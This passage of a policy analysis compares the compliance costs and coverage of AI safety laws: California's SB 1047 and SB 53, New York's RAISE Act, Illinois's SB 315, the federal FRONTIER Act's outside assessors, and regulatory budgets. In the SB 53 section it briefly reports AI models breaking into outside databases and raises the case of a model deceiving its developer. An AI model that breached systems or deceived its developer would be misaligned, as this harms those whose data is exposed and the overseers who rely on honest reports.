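The disputes are about the starting level of costs and the number of businesses covered. Resolving them would not show whether costs would keep growing, because each forecaster assumed a fixed list of tasks. Renda and colleagues noted that standards for AI would change quickly and that companies would have to keep updating their procedures. They budgeted for one full-time employee to do this, at €62,400 every year. If tougher standards eventually required three employees, the forecast would not include the added cost.

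Actual spending can't settle the question yet either. The study assumed the law would take effect in 2022, but the high-risk duties won't apply until the end of 2027. The first useful evidence on growth will come a few years after that, if companies record the hours they spend on the same kind of system each year.

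## How California narrowed its frontier AI law

In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very expensive AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Both bills use the same computing-power threshold, so they show how far a legislature can cut compliance costs by changing which companies a law covers and what it requires of them. SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can compare what companies spent to comply with each.

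### The two bills

The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with SB 53 as enacted. The text of SB 53 comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in training costs, plus some expensive modified versions | Over 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning |
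| Company size | No test | Heavier duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a frontier AI framework and follow it |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut its models down | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
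| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent for later violations, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would also have imposed many smaller duties. Before release, a developer would have had to test whether its model could cause critical harm, which mostly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would have had to keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. Every year, a senior executive would have had to sign a statement describing the remaining risks.

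Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes that lawmakers made to satisfy opponents. They dropped a requirement for yearly audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

The audits would have started in 2030 because the new industry of AI auditors needed time to grow, according to the committee's July 2025 analysis. The committee's analysis of SB 1047 had proposed audits from 2028, but the final bill required them from 2026. That would have given developers about 16 months to hire auditors from an industry that barely existed, which would likely have made audits expensive.

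The shutdown requirement probably wouldn't have cost much. It applied only to training runs and models that the developer controlled, so a company wouldn't have had to switch off copies that other people had downloaded. The July draft of SB 53 reduced the requirement to a duty to disclose whether the company could shut a model down, and the final law has no shutdown provision.

SB 53 also requires fewer incident reports. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model if the theft clearly raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, it has to report a theft only if it results in death or injury. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Ziosi and colleagues, notes that AI models have broken into outside databases since SB 53 passed. A break-in that injures nobody may not count as a critical safety incident, unless the model also deceived its developer in a way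 that made a catastrophe more likely. The report says California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Reasonable care and self-written frameworks

The biggest difference is who decides how much safety work is enough. Under SB 1047, a court would have decided whether a developer had taken reasonable care. The bill required courts to consider the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with other developers' plans, and how thoroughly the developer investigated the risks. None of these factors would have settled the question, so a developer could have followed its own plan perfectly and still lost in court.

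The comparison with other developers could have raised costs without any change in the law. If one company doubled its testing, a competitor that kept testing at the old level would look worse in court. The competitor might then test more, which would raise the standard again.

The duty of reasonable care is limited in principle, because courts don't usually expect a company to take precautions that cost far more than the harm they would prevent. But there is no agreed way to measure how much a test lowers the chance of catastrophe, so a cautious lawyer would probably recommend more testing.

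SB 53 mostly leaves this decision to the developer. In its framework, a large developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it recognizes dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it protects its models from theft. According to the September committee analysis, the bill sets no specific standards for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

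In terms of the earlier formula, each developer chooses its tasks and the hours it spends on them. If the work becomes too expensive, the developer can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can therefore change its own stopping rule, which is about as strong a protection against open-ended cost growth as a law can give.

The legislature found that major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so much of the required work isn't new to them. The law mostly adds paperwork and the legal risk of breaking commitments that used to be optional.

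That legal risk gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that promises 40 tests and runs 39 breaks the law, while one that promises only ten and runs them all complies. The state can penalize a company for leaving out any of the ten subjects its framework must cover, but the law sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. Customers, journalists and employees can read the published framework and criticize it if it is weak, which may discourage companies from publishing the weakest frameworks.

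### How cheaper computing changes who is covered

The Biden administration first used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The paper cites the research group Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will have passed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Center calls the result a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

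SB 1047 dealt with this by adding a cost test. The bill covered a newly trained model only if training it used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud computing prices. The table shows how the test would have worked if computing prices had halved every two years from 2023, when 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million. It leaves out inflation.

| Year | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Operations needed to reach $100 million |
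|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $100m | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 2025 | $50m | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| 2027 | $25m | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2029 | $12.5m | 8 × 10²⁶ |

By 2029, a developer could have used seven times the original amount of computing without falling under the law. That would keep small companies out, but it would also exempt more powerful models every year. The gap would be wider than the table shows, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each operation. They can also use a large model to train a much smaller one that behaves similarly, a technique called distillation.

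SB 53 relies on the size of the company rather than the cost of the model, so more developers can cross its computing threshold without adding much compliance cost. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations but has less than $500 million in revenue needs to publish only a short report on each new model, with seven basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The developer must also report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, but the section that sets the fines mentions only large developers. Even if 50 more small companies crossed the threshold, most of them could probably write the report in a day.

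The revenue test also has problems. It counts all the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a small AI lab owned by a supermarket chain could count as large. But a startup that raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would get the lighter duties, even if it trained the world's most powerful model. The $500 million threshold doesn't rise with inflation, whereas SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts every year.

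The two bills also differed in who could change the thresholds. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the number of operations every year, although the agency couldn't have extended the law to newly trained models that cost less than $100 million. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, starting by January 1, 2027. This gives developers more certainty, but the law may be slow to change if small models become dangerous.

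The Center for Data Innovation would rather define frontier models by their capabilities, with a federal agency updating the definition regularly. This would track a model's danger more closely than the number of operations used to train it, but a developer might have to test its model to find out whether the law requires testing. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that let developers know before training starts whether they are covered.

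### Covering companies by what they spend

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, published a proposal to regulate frontier companies instead of individual models or uses, with coverage based on how much a company spends. According to the proposal, individual models are a poor target for regulation, and rules on particular uses of AI can hold back developers indirectly, because businesses that face compliance costs for using AI may buy less of it.

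If the law covered every company that spent at least $1 billion a year on AI research, it would apply to a company that spent $2 billion on ten models, each just below 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 wouldn't apply to that company. The startup with $5 billion from investors would also face the full duties once its research spending reached $1 billion a year. Companies would have no reason to stop a training run just short of a compute threshold, and they couldn't avoid the law by distilling their own large models into small ones.

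A spending test would still miss a small group that copied a dangerous model cheaply. It could also cover a company that spent $1 billion on AI to choose advertisements. The test needs a definition of AI research, which companies would try to interpret narrowly. With a spending floor, companies instead have a reason to count as much of their work as possible as safety research.

### What each side objected to

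Liability was one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) review of later state bills. The bill capped fines at a share of the model's computing cost, so a first violation involving a model with $100 million in computing costs could bring a fine of up to $10 million. But the attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, with no cap.

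Developers also worried about what other people might do with their models. According to the blogger thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the original developer would have stayed responsible for any version that somebody else modified using less than $10 million of computing. A company that let anyone download its model might therefore have been responsible for changes it had never seen.

The damages had no ceiling, but calling this unlimited liability is a bit misleading, because a developer could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care, and the bill covered only harms that its model had caused or materially helped to cause.

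The objection that SB 1047 would burden small companies is weaker. A company that spends over $100 million on one training run isn't small, and the bill covered companies that modified somebody else's model only if they spent more than $10 million doing so. Small companies could have suffered indirectly if large developers had stopped sharing their models to avoid lawsuits.

Some opponents thought SB 53 was too expensive as well. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that bills like California's and New York's required complex and costly procedures, and that the costs to other states far outweighed the local benefits. They were writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Their article appeared three days before the September 5 version of SB 53, which included many of the cuts.

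Newsom's veto message focused on a different complaint, that SB 1047 applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, while smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. SB 53 doesn't solve this problem, because it keeps the same threshold for the number of operations and adds a revenue test, which leaves small developers with even fewer obligations. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that it might need to pass another law if smaller companies' models become a serious risk.

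Supporters of SB 1047 object, largely correctly, that SB 53 saves money by dropping the duties that would have reduced risk. The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models could easily have been SB 1047's most expensive duty. If a company expected a new model to earn $100 million a month, a three-month delay to fix a dangerous ability would cost it $300 million, probably far more than the tests. But that delay would also protect the public. Under SB 53, a company can find a serious risk, describe it in its report, and release the model anyway if its own framework allows that.

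Lawmakers could probably have kept the duties to report stolen models and to be able to shut models down without adding much to anyone's costs. Reporting a theft means filling in a form, and a company that runs a model on its own computers should already be able to turn it off.

The best argument for the lighter law is that nobody knew enough in 2025 to write good detailed requirements. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, since acting too early could lock in policies that don't work. The American Enterprise Institute usually favors lighter regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. On this view, the loss of safety is temporary only if legislators act on what they learn.

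### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed certain risks. It also had a $100 million computing-cost test and covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 replaced both with California's definitions. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York removed an audit requirement after months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence.

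*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences between the two states' laws as minor but meaningful. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports may affect cost the most. A company has to keep lawyers and engineers on call to meet it, and a developer that operates in both states will probably use the faster process everywhere. New York also creates an office to oversee developers, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026).

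Illinois's SB 315 copies California's thresholds but adds yearly outside audits from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so the company still controls most of the auditor's workload. The audit makes it harder for the company to break a promise, but each promise adds to the cost of the audit. If the company promises 60 tests, and the auditor spends 20 hours checking each one at $400 an hour, the checking costs $480,000. If it promises only 30, the checking costs half as much.

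Since the three states use nearly the same definitions, a developer can write one framework and adjust it slightly for each state. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, uses the same threshold and would place a three-year block on state laws on developing AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### Costs in the first year

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but no one seems to have published a measurement of what it costs developers. The closest figure is Rinehart's highest estimate for New York's RAISE Act, about $560,000 in the first year, which is 0.1 percent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53. Language models produced that estimate before amendments brought New York's law closer to California's.

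Ziosi and colleagues list several decisions that California still has to make, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. Both decisions would affect the cost of complying.

Three state reports are due by January 1, 2027, covering safety incidents, whistleblower complaints and possible changes to the thresholds. The law doesn't require any of them to include how much companies spend on compliance. California could learn a lot about that spending by asking each large developer to record its hours and its payments to outside assessors.

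## The FRONTIER Act and the market for AI safety assessors

Under California's law, developers decide how much safety work to do. H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would make the largest developers pay an outside assessor to judge whether that work is good enough. The bill limits which companies need an assessor, but not the assessor's fee or workload. In most cases, developers wouldn't have to act on the assessor's advice, which probably limits their costs more than anything else in the bill.

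### Who would need an assessor

The bill covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It sorts them by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | None |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Compliance audit every year |
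| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Compliance audit every year, plus ongoing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO) |

A compliance audit, as in Illinois, checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. An IVO judges whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, compares the difference to grading an essay. A professor can see at a glance whether a student answered the question, but judging the argument takes much longer.

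Very large developers would have to buy both reviews. The two overlap because the IVO must also determine whether the developer conforms to its framework. The bill doesn't forbid one firm from doing both jobs, which might avoid some of the duplication.

The spending test covers money for security and evaluation as well as training, so a company couldn't escape it by relabelling its research as safety work. According to a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, tying coverage to research spending lets smaller companies focus on building technology.

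King points out that, because of the revenue test, a company could spend well over $10 billion before it sold anything and never need an IVO. It wouldn't need a compliance audit or a published framework either, because even the large tier requires $50 million in revenue. King would apply the top tier to any developer that meets either the revenue test or the spending test.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. This protects small developers from a regulator that wants to cover more companies, although more companies could still cross the existing thresholds as spending on AI grows. But developers may learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and only Congress could bring those models under the law. King thinks the official should be able to lower the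 computing threshold as well as raise it.

The bill grew out of a discussion draft from June 2026 called the Great American AI Act. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft describes a single upper tier, in which every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have needed an IVO. Two hypothetical developers show what changed, assuming that the June figures were annual, as California's are:

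- A developer with $800 million in yearly revenue that spent $6 billion on AI over three years would have needed an IVO under the June draft. Under the July bill it needs only a compliance audit.
- A developer with $30 million in yearly revenue that spent $1.5 billion over three years would have had no duties as a frontier developer under the June draft, which the Future of Privacy Forum says applied only above $50 million in revenue. Under the July bill it must publish a framework and pay for a compliance audit.

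Compared with the June draft, the July bill requires the expensive review for fewer companies and the cheaper one for some companies that the draft would not have covered.

### What could make the work grow

An IVO would have to report at least every six months, and more often if it judged that the risks required it. The IVO would therefore set the schedule for its own paid work. If each report cost $5 million, a developer would pay $10 million a year at the minimum frequency and $60 million if the IVO reported every month.

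The Under Secretary could also demand extra assessments at any time, for example to check an earlier finding or to monitor a significant change in risk. The bill sets no yearly maximum. A "substantial modification" to a model could justify an extra assessment, and the term can cover a new feature if that feature makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Developers add features constantly, so the number of extra assessments could depend heavily on how the Under Secretary defines the term.

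The IVO would also have to send the government a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that new information had undermined an earlier finding. The developer would then have seven days to explain its response, so it would need staff ready all year even if no such report ever came.

The task list could grow too. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, review them every year, and update them as "necessary or appropriate." The Under Secretary could add requirements without having to show that they are worth their cost, whereas SB 53 lets a developer shorten its own list of promises.

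The rules on revoking licenses would probably raise costs the most. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified fail to meet the safety standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix, and can show that the models failed because the developer didn't make the fix. An IVO could protect itself by listing every weakness it can think of and recommending a fix for each. A report with 200 recommendations would give the IVO a defense for 200 kinds of failure, and the developer would have 14 days to describe its response to all of them.

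The government must also revoke the license if new technology makes the IVO's methods obsolete. This is sensible, because outdated tests may miss new dangers. But IVOs would then have to keep developing new tests, and they would presumably pass the cost on to their clients.

More capable models may also take longer to check, even if the rules stay the same. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, partly because it is harder to understand why they act as they do.

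### What would hold costs down

The bill gives IVOs immunity from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries that an IVO caused through willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Fear of legal consequences deterred some European certifiers from testing software, so immunity should persuade more firms to become IVOs. They also wouldn't need to pay for insurance against a disaster.

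Immunity would only partly reduce defensive testing, because IVOs would still fear losing their licenses. It would also prevent people harmed because of an IVO's carelessness from suing it. Compliance auditors wouldn't get this immunity, so they might charge extra for the legal risk even though their work is simpler.

A developer could release a model without waiting for the IVO's approval, which could save it far more than any limit on fees would. The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days.

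Under the bill, large developers would also pay a registration fee based on the cost of running the registry. The fee should be trivial for a company that spends $1 billion on AI.

Congress's audit office would report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity, and any barriers to entry. Congress would learn of a shortage from the report, but the report itself couldn't fix one. The bill doesn't require the report to cover IVOs' fees, which seems like an oversight, since IVOs would already have to tell the regulator about their revenue.

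The bill doesn't cap what an assessor may charge. Its only restriction on the price of a compliance audit is that payment can't depend on the result, and it has no price rule for IVOs. The Under Secretary could write other rules "reasonably necessary" to run the licensing system, but this probably wouldn't allow a price ceiling. Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that courts have recently been skeptical of agencies that read such powers broadly. Bullock was writing about similar language in the June draft.

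### Whether developers must follow the advice

The changes an assessment recommends could easily cost a developer more than the assessment report itself. An IVO might tell the developer to rebuild its security, retrain a model, or stop using the model internally.

The bill calls these changes "recommended" corrective actions. The developer must describe what it has done or intends to do about them. The IVO must then give a written opinion on whether that response is adequate, which the developer must include in a report to the government. A developer that ignores this procedure faces a fine of up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no penalty for responding on time and declining to make a change.

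A recommendation could become binding in two ways. First, the Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license." The phrase appears in a list of rules for IVOs, so it isn't clear whether it would let the Under Secretary give orders to developers. Second, an emergency order can state what a developer must fix before it can resume work. Breaking an order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

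For ordinary risks, then, the developer keeps control of its own spending. It would still face pressure, because it must publish the IVO's report with only limited redactions. If the IVO finds the safeguards against bioweapons inadequate and the developer does nothing, its customers and future plaintiffs can read that finding.

This saves developers money by leaving some known risks in place. Bullock criticized the June draft because it might not require a developer to do anything meaningful in response to its auditor. Fathom praised the July bill but asked Congress for stronger tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

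### A pass mark that ignores the cost of safeguards

The IVO would judge developers against a standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." A developer meets it if its safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. One way to write this is:

expected benefits > chance of catastrophe × harm from catastrophe

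Under this standard, the IVO has no reason to ask for more once a model's benefits clearly exceed its risk. This is a stopping rule, at least on paper, and it is more definite than a duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably achievable.

But the standard looks at the model as a whole. It doesn't ask whether one more safeguard would prevent more harm than it costs, and the answers can differ. Here are two hypothetical models:

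| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits | $50bn | $50bn |
| Expected catastrophic harm now | $20bn | $55bn |
| Expected harm with one more safeguard | $15bn | $49bn |
| Cost of the safeguard | $10m | $8bn |
| Needed to pass? | No | Yes |
| Prevents more harm than it costs? | Yes | No |

Model A already passes, so its developer can refuse a $10 million safeguard that would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. Model B can pass only with an $8 billion safeguard that prevents just $6 billion of harm. With the safeguard, Model B's benefits exceed its risk by $1 billion, but the safeguard costs $8 billion, so society is $7 billion worse off than if the developer had scrapped the model.

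By contrast, regulators can use the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's price per unit of radiation to compare each safeguard's cost with its benefit, but not to judge whether a whole reactor is worth running. A law could use both tests by requiring a developer to pass the overall test and then to pay for any further safeguard that prevents more harm than it costs. This would protect people better, but it would cost developers of models like A more.

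The pass mark also permits more danger as models become more valuable. Suppose a model would produce $1 trillion in benefits but have a one in ten chance of killing a million people. At $9 million a life, the expected harm is $900 billion, so the model passes. Most people would find that appalling, and an IVO would probably refuse to approve the model, but the definition alone would allow it.

The bill also doesn't specify what to compare the benefits with. If customers can already get $45 billion of Model A's benefits from an older, safer model, then Model A adds only $5 billion compared with that model. It would fail on that comparison because its expected harm is $20 billion, so the choice of baseline could affect the result more than months of testing.

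Since no one can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe precisely, an IVO couldn't tell whether a model was just above the pass mark or well below it. It would also know that the government might judge its decision after an accident, when the danger would seem obvious. A cautious IVO would therefore keep recommending safeguards until it had a wide safety margin.

### What an assessment might cost

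Both kinds of review could vary greatly in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to work even if somebody is trying to deceive the auditor. It finds that even the best outside assessments of AI today use less confidential information than audits in established industries do. The FRONTIER Act would require ongoing assessment with access to unredacted records, staff and systems, so the price of today's narrower tests would be a poor guide to its cost.

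The table shows what three hypothetical yearly fees would mean for a developer just above each threshold. It multiplies each fee by three to match the 36-month period.

| Yearly fee | Share of $1bn AI spending | Share of $50m revenue | Share of $10bn AI spending | Share of $5bn revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | 0.3% | 6% | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| $10m | 3% | 60% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| $50m | 15% | 300% | 1.5% | 3% |

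A very large developer could afford even $50 million a year, which is 1.5 percent of its AI spending and far below the one-third share that Bengio and colleagues proposed for safety. For a developer that has only just become large, the same fee would be three times its revenue. That developer needs only a compliance audit, which should be much cheaper, and it must have investors or a parent company if it spends $1 billion with only $50 million of sales. The bill protects it by requiring less work, so the protection would weaken if compliance audits became more thorough.

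The fee is also only part of the cost. In the first year of Sarbanes-Oxley audits, the auditor's fee made up 24 to 30 percent of large companies' total cost. If AI assessments were similar, a $10 million fee would mean a total cost of about $33 million to $42 million, mostly for the developer's own staff. AI companies might need fewer staff hours because much of their work is already in digital records, or more because they would have to protect secret code from the assessors.

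### How licensing could create a shortage

To get a license, an IVO would have to show that its staff are qualified, its methods are adequate, and it is independent of the AI industry. There is a good reason for each requirement, but a strict test of independence would exclude many of the best candidates, because the people who know most about testing frontier models often work for AI developers or are paid by them.

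Prices can rise steeply when the law requires developers to hire a licensed assessor and few firms have a license. Suppose five developers each need 20,000 hours of assessment a year, but licensed IVOs can supply only 80,000 hours. Some customers would normally buy less as the price rose, but all five developers must have an assessor, so they would bid against each other until the IVOs rushed the work or more people entered the profession.

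A price ceiling wouldn't create the missing 20,000 hours. It would stop IVOs from profiting from the shortage, but it would also make the work less attractive to new firms. The IVOs would probably give each developer a shorter assessment.

The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client, so developers wouldn't have to hire an IVO before any existed. However, one licensed IVO would be enough to trigger the duty, and every very large developer might then have to hire that one. Congress could reduce this risk by delaying the duty until there were at least three IVOs with enough capacity for everyone. Unlike the EU's voluntary code, the FRONTIER Act has no exception for a developer that can't find a qualified assessor.

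The government might also be slow to issue licenses. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions. The bill authorizes no money for the office and gives it no special power to hire technical experts. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the agency in charge, let it pay experts above the normal government scale, and allowed it to collect fees from IVOs and large developers.

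The narrower fee power may cost developers more than it saves them. If ten developers each paid $2 million a year, the office would have $20 million to review applications. Those fees could easily cost developers less than a year of assessments from a monopolist. Congress could also fund the office from general taxes, as it would have to under the current bill.

An IVO could also lose its license suddenly. If one of three equal-sized IVOs lost its license after an accident, a third of the assessment capacity would be gone just when the government wanted more assessments. The remaining two could raise their prices.

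Connecticut limits supply more directly. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a pilot program there in which the state may approve up to five IVOs. Companies don't have to use one, but certification would help them in court.

Compliance auditors under the FRONTIER Act need demonstrated competence but no license. More firms could offer these audits, including accounting and cybersecurity firms that hire a few AI experts, so the audits should cost less. But weak auditors would be harder to keep out.

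### Whether competition would keep prices down

Supporters expect competition to discipline IVOs. In 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets," in which the government sets safety goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best ways of meeting them. King applies this idea to the FRONTIER Act and argues that no developer would want an assessor with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or more expensive than its rivals.

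Fathom has turned a related proposal into model legislation. In its statement on the FRONTIER Act, Fathom argues that competition would improve testing methods and make verifiers accountable, but it makes no claim about price. Still, an IVO that learned to automate its tests could charge less than one that ran them by hand.

The bill removes a limit on fees that Fathom's own version includes. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, companies opt in to verification because it earns them trust and legal clarity. If that is worth $8 million a year to a company, no IVO can charge it more than $8 million a year. Under the FRONTIER Act, the alternative to hiring an IVO is a fine of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, and possibly a court order. Developers would pay very high fees to avoid that, so keeping fees reasonable would depend entirely on competition.

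Competition could also lower prices by making IVOs less strict. Developers would choose their own IVOs, and nothing in the bill stops them from replacing a strict one with a lenient one. Bullock predicts that auditors paid by developers will, by default, compete to cause their customers the least trouble. AI Frontiers makes a similar objection and proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead.

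Licensing is the defense against lenient assessments. An IVO that approves everything may lose its license, and therefore its business, after the first serious failure, and the government can set minimum requirements for assessments. But catastrophes may be so rare that a lenient IVO could make money for years before anyone found out. The government would need to repeat some assessments itself or order a second opinion, which the bill allows, and these checks would add to the cost.

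An IVO would thus have a reason to do too much work, because it might lose its license, and a reason to do too little, because it might lose its client. Which reason is stronger would probably depend on the number of IVOs. In the first few years, when there are one or two, developers would have nowhere else to go, and assessments would be strict and expensive. If ten firms later competed for a handful of clients, the greater danger would be that assessments became cheap and useless. The bill's yearly market report should therefore cover both problems, since a fall in prices could mean that assessments had become less thorough.

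### The White House Accord

Some developers may hire outside auditors before Congress acts, because the accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September includes outside safety audits. The accord is voluntary, and AP reports that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

If several of these companies hired auditors at the same time, they could drive up prices by competing for the same few experts. But they would have more bargaining power than under the FRONTIER Act, because they could agree on a narrow audit or refuse an excessive price without paying a fine.

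If the companies published what they paid their auditors and how many hours the auditors worked, Congress would have some real prices to use before making audits mandatory.

### Where the bill stands

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act. The House sent it to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine the bill with other parts of the June draft in time for a vote in December. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets on January 3, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

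Democrats will then control both chambers, and they may want a stricter version. On November 19, Trahan outlined revisions that would expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The full text hadn't appeared by late November. Binding orders would fix the biggest safety weakness in the July bill but remove its main protection against expensive recommendations. Requiring officials to show that a correction is worth its cost, as nuclear regulators must for existing plants, would restore some of that protection.

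The July version of the bill bars states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. Under Trahan's outline, the revised version would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would also reject a bill that stops states from going further.

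Stronger state laws could protect people better, but they could also make developers pay for the same work twice. From 2028, a company might need one audit of its framework for Illinois and another for the federal government. To avoid such duplication between states, Fathom's *Independent oversight marketplace for AI* suggests that states running their own verification accept one another's results, as they do with driver's licenses. Congress could let one audit satisfy both governments if it met the stricter standard.

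## Regulatory budgets that cap the total cost of rules

The FRONTIER Act would let a federal office add safety requirements every year with no limit on their total cost. A regulatory budget would limit that cost by capping the compliance costs that an agency's rules may add in a year. An agency that reaches the cap must repeal old rules before it can issue a new one.

President Trump has ordered regulatory budgets twice. In 2017, the White House's *Reducing Regulation and Controlling Regulatory Costs* required agencies to pick two rules to repeal for each new one and to add no net cost that year. President Biden revoked the order in January 2021. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) required ten repeals for each new rule and a net cost "significantly less than zero" for the rest of that fiscal year. For later years, the director of the White House budget office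 sets a limit on each agency's net cost, which can allow an increase or require a cut.

Canada and Britain tried versions of this earlier. Canada's one-for-one rule, which became law in 2015, requires regulators to offset only administrative costs. Applied to AI, it would count the hours a developer spends writing up its safety framework but not the cost of its tests. Britain began with one-for-one in 2011, then moved to two-for-one and three-for-one. Its ratios applied to costs, so a department that added £1 million of costs under the two-for-one rule had to find £2 million of savings and could not comply by repealing trivial rules.

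### How the 2025 order counts costs

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of the White House budget office that reviews new rules, does the accounting. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* assumes that rules last forever and discounts future costs by 7 percent a year. A permanent rule that costs $200 million a year therefore counts as about $2.9 billion ($200 million ÷ 0.07). Delaying a duty with the same annual cost by one year saves only $200 million, which isn't enough to offset the permanent rule.

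*Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) explains what agencies may count as costs and savings. Government fees and fines mostly don't count as costs, because they only move money from one party to another. An agency that has traditionally treated lower medical bills as a benefit of its safety rules can't subtract them from the cost of a new one. Agencies can save surplus repeals for a later year. A cabinet department counts as a single agency, so its offices can use each other's savings, but moving savings between departments requires the budget director's approval.

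An agency needs an offset only for a "significant" rule, usually one that affects the economy by at least $100 million a year or raises new legal or policy questions. The order exempts rules on national security, immigration, foreign affairs and an agency's own staffing. Rules with tiny costs may also qualify. In an emergency, an agency can usually issue the rule first and find the offset later.

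### What the repeals achieved

Officials reported large savings under both orders, but the ratios they published depend heavily on what they counted.

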